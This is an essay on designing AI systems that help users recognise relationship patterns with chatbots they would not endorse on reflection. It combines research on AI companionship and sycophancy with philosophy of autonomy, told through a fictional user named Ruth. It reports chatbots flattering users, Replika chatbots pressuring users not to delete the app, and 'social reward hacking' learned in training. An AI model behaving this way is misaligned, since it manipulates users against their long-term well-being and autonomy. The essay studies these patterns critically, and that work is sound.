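# Helping users of AI systems recognise relational dynamics they would not endorse on reflection

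## How influence works inside a relationship with an AI system

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which companies first train to continue text and then adjust using human ratings. People use chatbots to write, code and look things up, and many also discuss their private lives with them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of this use involved general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. An AI companion is therefore any chatbot that someone uses mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, however its maker markets it.

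People who often talk with an AI system tend to develop patterns in how they interact with it. One user asks its opinion before every decision, while another gets praise for whatever she writes and comes to expect it. These patterns are relational dynamics, the ways a user and an AI system treat and affect each other over repeated exchanges, such as deference, validation or dependence. Some do people good and many are harmless. But a user who is part of a pattern may not see how it works, and then she can't decide whether she wants it.

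In half a sentence of its conclusion, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) asks engineers for systems that help users recognise "relational dynamics they would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". This is a large demand, because engineers would have to find the dynamic, work out what a particular user would think of it after reflection, and show it to her without merely replacing the chatbot's influence with their own.

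In an invented example, Ruth lives with her partner and quarrels with him about ordinary things such as money, his mother and whose turn it was to book the car in. After each quarrel she describes it to a chatbot, which has only her account to go on and tells her each time that she was right. She feels better, but over some months she apologises less and less without noticing.

Ruth is fictional, so her story is not evidence, but published research does discuss the worry behind it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the long-term risks of AI use, including a distorted sense of responsibility in conflicts. It cites early research suggesting that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, can leave people less willing to repair a damaged relationship.

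### What makes exchanges feel like a relationship

Kirk, Gabriel and their co-authors start from the user's perception. For their purposes, it largely doesn't matter whether the system feels anything about the user, because one-sided attachments between people already affect behaviour and well-being. Even a simple program can prompt such an attachment. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

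Kirk and colleagues draw on the psychology of human relationships for three features that make a string of exchanges feel like a relationship. Interdependence means that each party's actions affect how things turn out for the other. Irreplaceability means that the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place. Continuity means that the exchanges form a series in which earlier ones influence later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh in every session has little of these features, but Kirk and colleagues expect that to change as systems adapt to individual users and carry out more tasks for them. If Ruth's chatbot stores past conversations, it can bring up the quarrel from March, and it has details about her partner's mother that she would not want to retype for a rival product. What she tells it also shapes its answers, which in turn influence what she does at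 home.

Users describe much the same ingredients in their own accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. It traces the feeling of reciprocity to replies that fit what the user has just said, a history that seems shared, and the appearance of someone on the other side. The users generally knew that the companion was artificial but still reported guilt, obligation and grief. Because the sample came from searches for posts about attachment and overuse, it can't show how common these feelings are, but it does show that people can have them while knowing the companion is artificial. This counts against relying on reminders that the chatbot is a program, since many attached users already know that.

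The feeling can also form quickly, without a long shared history. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. People who don't already have an AI companion may take longer.

### Social reward hacking

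Developers train AI systems to score well on some measurable reward. Reward hacking is when a system scores well in ways its developers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clear up. Kirk and colleagues extend the idea to social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to gain short-term reward, such as longer chats or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Their clearest example is flattery. Another is putting emotional pressure on users not to leave, as chatbots on the companion app Replika have done by trying to talk users out of deleting the app.

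Nobody has to plan any of this. If the people who rated a model's answers during training preferred comforting ones, training makes comforting answers more likely, and Ruth receives them without anyone having decided that she should stop apologising. Kirk and her co-authors suspect that social reward hacking is most worrying when it is unplanned like this, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate attempt by an outsider.

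The relationship also affects the evidence about whether it is good for the user. Developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed and her feedback as a measure of how well the system serves them. Denton and colleagues argue that in a sustained relationship, the system influences both her goals and her feedback. After half a year, Ruth may rate a validating answer highly in part because she has learned to expect validation, so her ratings cannot establish whether the pattern is good for her. Denton and colleagues call the reliance on such immediate signals "alignment myopia", though they add that training methods are only one cause of the harms they describe.

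The best test so far of whether people's short-term and long-term judgments differ is a pair of randomised trials that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran with 3,534 people. They made five versions of one open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. To do this they used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that experimenters can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood but grew sadder about conversations ending, and both trends were steeper with the relationship-seeking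 versions.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. An estimated one additional person falls into this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The AI's appeal and participants' attachment to it both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

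These are modest shifts on rating scales, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A month with a relationship-seeking version made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but a comparison with people who had only one session suggests that they missed a benefit more than they were directly harmed. The trials do support a narrower claim that matters for social reward hacking: ratings from a single session, the kind that developers typically train on, overstate how much people will like the same behaviour a month later.

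Applying the definition requires saying what "long-term well-being" means. Kirk and colleagues take three needs from an established psychological theory and pose an open question about each.

- Competence is the experience of mastering something. Should a system give users what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of later growth? Ruth gets relief, and less practice at making up after a quarrel.
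- Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. How can a person keep it inside a relationship that keeps reshaping her preferences? Ruth's view of who was at fault may by now owe a good deal to the chatbot.
- Relatedness is the experience of belonging and connection. How should the value of AI companionship weigh against the need for other people? Ruth may feel well supported in the evenings while the relationship at home gets worse.

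A designer can use the needs to decide where to look, but not how to weigh comfort against practice. Two sensible people in Ruth's position could disagree about that balance.

### Hidden influence and manipulation

Whether the chatbot manipulates Ruth depends on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement has practical consequences.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion offers a person reasons that she can weigh, and coercion removes her acceptable alternatives. Both are done openly, and she usually knows what is happening. A manipulator, by contrast, influences her decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand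 what was affecting her decision. A manipulator can do this by deceiving her, or by playing on her desires or emotions. On this view, manipulation harms her autonomy because she acts for reasons she cannot recognise.

Much of this fits Ruth. Her wish to hear that she was right is a weakness of the relevant sort, and she does not notice its effect. But the intention is missing unless someone at the company wanted this result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four separate dimensions, and define covertness as a matter of degree. A system can learn manipulative behaviour from human text that contains it, or from training on approval and clicks, without its designers planning it. They also warn that covertness is hard to measure, because users may be wrong about what a system does,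 and merely asking whether it changed them can prompt a yes.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects any link between manipulation and hiddenness. Two cases look like manipulation even though neither is hidden. In the first, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see plainly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In the second, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

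Klenk also argues, without relying on examples, that manipulation need not be hidden. If it had to be, it would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it, and whether a salesman manipulates would depend on how alert his customer is. Customers who could have caught him would seem to share the blame, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public instead of regulating those who influence it.

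Susser and his co-authors reply that they suspect cases like the father's are failed attempts at covert influence, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other consideration. If knowledge does restore control in this way, then showing Ruth the pattern gives her most of the help she needs. But if people can see an influence clearly and be moved by it anyway, as the marketing expert is, Ruth may read an accurate notice, agree with every word and carry on as before. Whether knowledge restores control is at least partly an empirical question, and a designer should not assume that it does.

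Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but does not care whether the method used shows her any reasons she has for it. A company comes close to this if it tunes a chatbot for approval without caring whether the chatbot's answers give Ruth any grounds for thinking she was right. In Klenk's view, careless influence is not always wrong. Parents, for example, often use it on small children.

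A designer can help Ruth without settling what counts as "manipulation". A more useful concept is hidden influence, meaning any influence whose existence, workings or purpose the influenced person does not notice. Such influence can be unintentional, and it still counts as hidden if she could have discovered it with a little effort. Calling influence hidden does not imply that it is bad, since much hidden influence is harmless and some open influence is harmful.

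### What a user can fail to notice

The existence, the working and the purpose of an influence can each stay hidden while the other two are known.

People may not notice that they are being influenced. In three workshops for *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025), 22 qualitative researchers used a chatbot to help analyse fictional interviews. The team then compared the chat logs with what participants said about AI. One participant described it as a car they were driving, but praised it in the chat with "Excellent work!" Others went from giving orders to deferring much as a student would within minutes, often after the system had changed its own tone. The team uses the term "relational dissonance" for the gap between how people describe their relation to an AI system and how they actually interact with it, and finds that people mostly don't notice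 this gap during the exchange.

They do not regard the gap as an error, because they do not think there is a correct way to relate to such a system. The sample is small, and people who praise a chatbot may just be being polite. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on self-description alone. Ruth would probably say that she uses the chatbot to vent, and only reading her conversations in order would show that she now asks it who was right.

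A user may also notice the influence and misunderstand how it works. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, argue that users of companions correctly see the system adapting to them but are wrong about why. A long relationship changes a person's nervous system, whereas the model behind a companion ordinarily stays the same. The companion adapts because the surrounding software feeds stored notes and past messages into the model with each new request, and anyone with access can edit or delete that text. A user who believes that knowing her has changed the companion may read care and mutual commitment into its adaptation.

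The paper is conceptual and reports that direct tests are scarce, but the trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues offer one relevant result. Among participants whose model had no memory of earlier sessions, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did. They apparently took warmth for familiarity. Actual memory, which participants detected easily, had little effect on most outcomes. For Ruth the misreading would matter a great deal, because she could take "You were right" as the judgment of a friend who knows the couple, when it comes from a model that has only one side of every quarrel and has been trained in a way that inclines it to agree.

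Finally, users may not see the purpose behind the influence. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with companions end, found that many users spoke of the companion as separate from the model and the company. One said of a companion that had moved between services, "now he's running in Kindroid". Some described the platform as an adversary acting on their companion. Not everyone separated the two, but those who do will find it hard to see the companion's warmth as a feature of a product, made by a company that may gain from longer conversations.

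In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion that had a hidden goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept pressing for more about their feelings, so they noticed the influence without knowing its aim. Afterwards the researchers revealed the goals, the strategies and the profiles that the system had built of each participant. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others felt disenchanted. Disclosing a system's purpose can therefore take away something people valued, and designers have to take that loss into account.

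Ruth needs different information to fill each gap. She might need to learn that the chatbot has taken her side in all of the last fifteen quarrels, or that it has heard only her version and tends to agree, or that its maker may profit when she comes back. A notice about one of these may still leave her unaware of the others.

### The steps of the task

The designer is whoever decides what to detect, what to show and what to do. This may be a company, a researcher, a regulator, or an AI system acting for one of them. In a case like Ruth's, the designer works in this order.

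1. Choose a standard. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of something after she has considered it with accurate information and in fair conditions for thought. The designer has to say what counts as accurate and fair before asking whether Ruth's pattern passes.
2. Detect the dynamic. A single comforting reply shows little, so the designer needs a way to find patterns across many conversations and to know how often that method errs.
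3. Find out what the user would endorse. Her ratings and her habits are poor guides, because the relationship may have shaped both.
4. Limit the designer's own values. Someone who thinks that couples should apologise more will find a problem in Ruth's chats sooner than someone who thinks that she has given in for too long. This step bears on all the others, and the designer should complete it before showing her anything.
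5. Disclose the influence. A general warning tells every user the same thing, whatever has happened in their conversations. A specific disclosure points to what the system did in Ruth's own.
6. Act on the answer. Ruth's considered verdict, the conclusion she reaches after reflection, may be to endorse the dynamic, to reject it or to remain undecided, and the system has to behave differently in each case.

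## What it means to endorse a relationship on reflection

Suppose someone shows Ruth that her chatbot has taken her side in every quarrel since the spring. She thinks about it and replies that she likes it that way. A designer needs to know whether her answer counts as endorsement on reflection. It may not if she is still angry with her partner when she gives it, or if months of the chatbot's agreement have shaped what she considers a fair argument. Kirk and her colleagues ask for help with dynamics that users would not endorse, but they do not explain in that half-sentence what endorsement requires.

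Philosophers have worked on this question for more than fifty years, mostly in debates about personal autonomy. Their examples include addicts, kidnap victims and the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but designers of AI systems will run into the same difficulties.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in the structure of their wills. Many animals want to do things, which he called first-order desires, but he thought only people also evaluate their desires and form desires about them. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003),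 his view is that a person acts autonomously when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire she acts on.

Ruth wants to hear that she was right. Her visits to the app after each quarrel and her high ratings for comforting answers are good evidence of that first-order desire, but they are very little evidence of whether she wants to act on it. She may be embarrassed by how much she needs the reassurance. A company could therefore have perfect records of use and still not know whether its users endorse what they are getting.

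The word "identify" is ambiguous, however. Ruth could identify with her wish for reassurance by admitting that it is part of her, but an addict can admit the same about his craving, so admission is too weak a sign of autonomy. She could also identify with the wish by approving of it, but that standard is too strong, because people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't fully approve of. A designer who flagged every dynamic that users didn't fully approve of would flag most of what people do.

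Judging a desire by whether the person approves of it also leads to a regress. Suppose Ruth does approve of her wish for reassurance. If the chatbot has told her for months that she deserves to feel supported, her approval may come from the same source as the wish. To check the approval she would need a third-order judgment, then a fourth to check the third, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, so that no further question remains for her. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Ruth might commit herself decisively because the chatbot's constant agreement has made her sure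 of herself, and she could not tell this from how firm her commitment was.

Most replies to the regress add conditions on how a person reflects instead of adding further levels. For example, her reflection must be free of certain distorting factors or have the right kind of history. This approach is more useful to a designer, who can check whether Ruth gave her answer in the middle of a chat with the system she was judging but can't check an endless series of approvals.

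### Preferences that follow the options

Some preferences raise doubts because a person formed or changed them in response to the options she had. These are called adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made a standard example of the fox in Aesop's fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. In Elster's account, the fox's preference changes without his awareness, to relieve the frustration of wanting what he can't get. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately trains her desires to suit her circumstances.

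Suppose the friend Ruth used to ring after a quarrel has moved abroad. Some months later, Ruth says that friends are tiring on this subject anyway and that she would rather talk to the chatbot. She seems much like the fox, but his story can be read in two ways. He may have formed a false belief that these grapes are sour, or his taste may have changed so that he no longer likes grapes of that kind. If Ruth wrongly believes that her friend would resent a call at that hour, learning the truth will correct her, but if she has really come to prefer typing to talking, she has made no factual mistake.

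In 2011, Ben Colburn agreed with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thought that Elster had not properly explained why. Colburn's explanation is that these preferences are covertly influenced, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them, and the explanation could not produce the preference if she saw it. If the fox saw that he had stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, he could not believe that he had judged them on their merits. Colburn concludes that people have not decided on such preferences for themselves. By this standard, Ruth's new taste for the chatbot is defective if it depends on her not seeing that her friend's departure produced it.

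Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. He argues that Colburn confuses two kinds of reason for a preference, its causes and the considerations that justify it. In one case that both philosophers discuss, a person discovers what caused her preference for ice cream and keeps it anyway. She may have a good reason to keep it, such as enjoying the taste. Bruckner also points out that what starts a preference can differ from what sustains it. Ruth may have turned to the chatbot because her friend had gone, and kept using it because writing a quarrel down helps her think.

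Bruckner notes that Colburn seems open to a further condition, under which a covertly influenced preference is defective only if the person would reject it on learning its origin. This is a sensible repair, but it changes the theory, because covert influence then becomes a sign that a preference may be defective, which a designer can check by considering how the person would respond to learning of it.

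Dorsey (2017) makes a more general objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He argues that if the usual examples are troubling, which he leaves open, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. People come to like the food they grow up with and to want careers that are open to them, and nobody thinks they need a warning about it. A tool that flagged every preference that had shifted since a user began talking with a chatbot would flag a lot of ordinary learning, so its designer needs some other reason to call a shift bad.

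In a 2009 article, Bruckner argued that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He distinguished them from unworthy preferences by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He later added that the person should reflect on both the content of the preference and the process that formed it. Ruth would therefore have to consider whether she likes talking to the chatbot, and whether she still likes it given that the habit began when her friend left and that the chatbot has agreed with her ever since.

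He acknowledged that the proposal does not specify what kind of reflection counts. Not just any reflection can, because people can reflect and then endorse preferences that contradict one another. But requiring full critical reflection, with complete information about every alternative, would clearly be too demanding. He left it to others to define a standard between these two.

Schermer (2013), in *Preference adaptation and human enhancement*, shows how much can go wrong if a designer ignores the gap and asks only whether people are content. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state engineers people to want what they have and to aspire to the social positions it has designed them for. Schermer argues that these very happy people may gain happiness while losing self-determination. Similarly, a chatbot that shaped its users to like it would score well on any satisfaction survey.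 Reflection alone might not help, since a thoroughly engineered citizen could learn exactly how she was made and still approve. Ruth's friend did not move abroad in order to change what Ruth wanted, whereas the state in the novel both supplies people's options and adjusts their preferences. If that is what makes the case disturbing, then Dorsey is right that adaptation itself is not the problem.

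### Whether she would disown it, knowing how it arose

John Christman gives the most fully developed account of how history bears on endorsement. He first stated it in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

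Ruth did not notice her habit forming, so in her case the question is whether she would have stopped it if she had realised in April that she was apologising less because a program kept agreeing with her.

The early version of Christman's account had two weaknesses that a designer could easily build into a product. Mele pointed out that it required people to be rational only when reflecting on how a desire developed, so they could still be quite irrational about the desire today. In correspondence, Christman accepted that he wanted rationality in the present as well. He raised the second problem himself in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), where he says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. A child who would have resisted the lessons can grow into an adult who is very glad of them. A designer who asks only whether the user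 would have resisted the process would still have to treat the adult's love of the piano as imposed.

In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman shifts the focus to a person's attitude to a trait in light of its history. Her opinion of the history alone does not decide whether she is autonomous. For example, someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the character it gave her. But a revolutionary may discover that she is devoted to the cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If this discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt.

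Ruth may dislike learning how the chatbot came to be so agreeable and still be glad to be firmer, because she used to apologise for things that were not her fault. Or she may no longer endorse her new firmness once she knows how little basis it has. An outsider who knows only how the change came about, even in detail, cannot tell which reaction she will have.

#### How much approval is enough

Christman also replaces identification with a weaker requirement, that the person would not be alienated from the trait. An alienated person feels bad about the trait, feels constricted by it as though by an outside force, and wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Someone can feel none of this and still fall well short of wholehearted approval. Christman thinks that some ironic acceptance of one's own tensions is inevitable and perhaps healthy. Philosophers have not settled the matter,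 and Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, criticises replacing identification with non-alienation.

A designer will have to choose between requiring wholehearted identification, in Frankfurt's sense, and requiring only that the user not be alienated from the dynamic. More dynamics will fail the first standard. Imagine that Ruth reads the account of her chats and says, "I know it flatters me. I'm vain. Leave it alone." She doesn't identify with the dynamic wholeheartedly, but she isn't alienated from it either. The phrase "would not reflectively endorse" covers both her lukewarm acceptance and a firm rejection, which call for different treatment. It seems better to take her at her word, because she understands the dynamic and wants to keep it. A standard that overrode her would demand more enthusiasm for a chatbot than most people have for their own habits.

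On Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, a person can endorse handing her decisions over to a machine, because neither account limits what people may want. Gerald Dworkin, who developed an account close to Frankfurt's, accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live at the command of others. Other philosophers require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive independence, which a person lacks if others constrain how she forms her desires and plans, even when she chose that position freely. The drawback is that "autonomous" then applies only to ways of life that a particular theory permits. Christman objects that for any process said to destroy autonomy, one can imagine somebody who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. A mild example is someone who is tired of deciding what to cook and lets a chatbot plan every meal. If the aim is to show people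 the dynamics that they themselves would reject, a standard that forbids endorsing deference is unsuitable, because it concerns what is good for people whatever they conclude.

#### What can spoil the reflection

Christman answers the regress by ruling out reflection whose result is fixed in advance. His examples of what can fix it are drugs that prevent settled concentration, intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas, and an education so narrow that she never learned to raise questions. He adds that the reflection may be piecemeal, so Ruth only has to consider one pattern, while relying on the rest of what she believes and cares about.

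This handles the easy cases but not a hard one that Christman describes in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*. Robert Young had proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning what process produced it. Christman objects that conditioning can be so severe that it also makes her identify with the desire, even after she knows its source. Checking that the desire fits with the rest of her life doesn't help either, because a manipulator can make a whole life coherent. Nothing suggests that a chatbot has conditioned Ruth this severely, but a weaker version of the worry applies to her. Suppose she has come to believe that a good partner never contradicts her when she is upset. She will still hold that belief when a designer asks her to reflect, even in a quiet room, and it may have come from the chats.

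Reflecting on a relationship can also weaken it. Christman imagines a woman telling her partner of many years over breakfast that she has been thinking about the value of their relationship. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may unsettle them both. Examining a commitment can also weaken it in the person who holds it. Reflection can mislead, too. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When he reflects, influenced by his strict Christian upbringing, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative, but his jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he feels.

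Suppose a widower talks with an AI companion each evening, and his children find this pathetic. When asked to reflect, he may condemn the habit even though it is doing him good, because he is thinking of their disapproval. Shame can distort a person's judgment as easily as flattery can. Designers who worry only about users who endorse a relationship too readily will overlook users who, like him, reject one that helps them.

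Christman accepts that people often know themselves poorly. He still thinks it is important in politics to treat them as the fundamental representatives of their own values and to ask for their considered view. He is writing about the legitimacy of governments. A chatbot company has far less authority over its users than a state has over its citizens, so if anything it has less excuse for replacing their judgment with its own.

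### The ideal adviser

Christman leaves people with their ordinary powers of thought, but other philosophers imagine them with better knowledge or reasoning. If a woman reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water, her desire to drink is a poor guide to what is good for her, and it is natural to ask what she would want if she knew. A survey that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls added careful reflection on what it would be like to carry out each plan, and John Harsanyi added a state of mind suited to rational choice. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the general form of such views: something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she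 would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure.

In 1979, Richard Brandt described a procedure in which a person vividly and repeatedly brings all the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational. Applying it to Ruth would mean repeatedly confronting her with what the chatbot did to see whether her wish for its agreement faded or lasted.

Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would have no desire to do so, because she would already know. Peter Railton's 1986 version solves this problem by asking what the informed self would want her actual self to want, which makes the ideal self an adviser. An informed Ruth could see who was at fault in a quarrel without first being comforted. The actual Ruth does need comfort, so the relevant question is what the informed Ruth would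 recommend to her.

Ideal-adviser theories have an obvious appeal for anyone building an AI system, because if a model could work out what the informed Ruth would advise, nobody would need to ask the real Ruth. The LessWrong survey compares these theories with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It notes that such an AI would need only a reasonably accurate method of finding out what is good for a person, whereas a philosophical definition of her good must give the right answer in every case.

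Even so, the objections are serious. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, as crazy88 and a co-author summarise them, is that a person's outlook changes, so she has a different ideal adviser at each moment, and these advisers may disagree. The informed Ruth of January might advise her to ring her sister, and the informed Ruth of June might see nothing wrong with the chatbot. It is hard to say whether the earlier or the later self should decide.

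Sobel then asks how an adviser could come to know the lives she has to compare. He argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. So the adviser would have to live each life in turn, lose her memory of it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook is not much like living it, and the process might well drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might find ordinary people so limited compared with herself that she judged them better off dead.

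Connie Rosati's objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review, apply more closely to Ruth's situation. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with something she cares about, and that her adviser may care about different things. To understand every option, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. For example, someone who bluntly lists her friends' faults may not feel how much it hurts them. Her adviser would have to feel it fully and might beg her to stop, but she could reply that this doesn't concern her, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Similarly, an informed Ruth who felt all of her partner's hurt might tell her to delete the app, and the actual Ruth could reasonably ask why this more compassionate person's wishes should decide how she spends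 her evenings.

Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate every life. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate either life fully, one already has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one of them. Relationships clearly involve this kind of choice. If Ruth spends ten years taking her quarrels to a chatbot, she may come to value calm and privacy, whereas if she spends them arguing in person, she may come to see no point in either.

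Norlin is not fully persuaded. He thinks Rosati shows that the ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that such a person is impossible. His more useful point is that Rosati's arguments count against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, but not against those that require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes roughly the middle ground that Bruckner was missing when she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

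The LessWrong survey suggests a different solution, in which a system could simulate several versions of a person, developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. The versions could then reach a decision without any of them having its memory wiped. Each member would still know only some of the lives it was voting on. A more practical drawback is that someone has to build the simulated Ruth, and if they get her wrong, the real Ruth has no way to notice unless someone asks her.

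One commenter on the survey points out that telling a chess programmer to make the computer play good moves doesn't help, however wisely a good move is defined, because the programmer needs a specification that a machine can at least approximate. Designers of AI systems have the same need. No one can apply the standard of an ideal adviser to Ruth, but a designer can go some way towards arranging the ordinary optimal conditions.

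### A working test

A designer can combine the parts of these theories that survived criticism into a test for actual people. A user endorses a relational dynamic on reflection if she meets four conditions.

1. She has an accurate account of the dynamic: that it exists, how it works, what purpose it serves and how it developed.
2. She has had time to think about it.
3. She thinks about it in conditions that the dynamic does not control.
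4. When someone asks whether she wants the dynamic to continue, she answers that she does.

If she meets the first three conditions and answers that she wants it to stop, she rejects it. If she meets them but has no settled answer, she is undecided, which is legitimate.

The need for an accurate account comes from Bruckner's requirement that reflection cover both content and process. The account should also include a fact that people often lack, which is that the system could behave differently. If Ruth believes that all chatbots agree with everyone, she may be content, like the fox, only because she thinks she can't have anything better. She should know that she could have a chatbot that asked what her partner had said. Requiring a complete account would bring back Sobel's objections, but the account has to contain whatever might reasonably change her answer, and it must not mislead her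 by being selective. Fifteen quotations in which the chatbot sided with her give a false picture if the designer has left out the five in which it gently disagreed.

No theory specifies how many hours or days reflection should take. Brandt's emphasis on repeated and vivid attention suggests that reading a notice once is not enough. Rosati's condition about distress suggests that the evening of a quarrel is the wrong time to reflect. Letting Ruth answer a few days later and change her answer afterwards would satisfy both with little inconvenience.

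For a designer, the condition about control replaces Frankfurt's decisive commitment as the answer to the regress. At a minimum, the chatbot whose behaviour Ruth is judging should not also explain that behaviour to her, comfort her about it and then collect her verdict. If it tends to agree with her, it will agree with whatever she starts to say. The condition also excludes anything else that guarantees a result, including a notice so alarming that only one reply seems respectable. The dynamic itself should not produce Ruth's approval of it, but she does not have to be free of every influence, since no one is.

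The test has a limit that rewording it cannot fix. A dynamic may still influence how a person thinks when the chatbot is off, as it would if Ruth had got her idea of a good partner from the chatbot. A designer can reduce this risk by making sure she hears from people outside the dynamic or rereads what she wrote before it began. The more a system has shaped someone's values, the less their endorsement proves, and in an extreme case like Huxley's it proves almost nothing.

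Finally, the test relies on an answer the user has actually given. Christman's theory concerns what a person would say if she reflected, and in *Defending Historical Autonomy* he admits that such hypothetical conditions are notoriously problematic because many irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined outcome. Ruth might reject the pattern if her partner had brought her tea that morning, but keep it if he had forgotten her birthday. Accidents can also affect a user's actual answer, but the designer can ask her again.

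If Ruth turns out not to endorse one pattern in her chats, that casts no doubt on her ability to run her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. It also notes that someone can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one respect, like a smoker who can't quit.

#### The effect, the means and the reason

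"Do you want this to continue?" can be hard to answer because a person may judge the parts of a dynamic differently. The piano pupil endorses the effect of his lessons but rejects the means. With an AI system, the person may also judge the reason it acts as it does. Software has reasons only in a loose sense, so "reason" here means whatever explains the behaviour, such as a training process that rewarded answers people approved of, or a company's interest in longer conversations.

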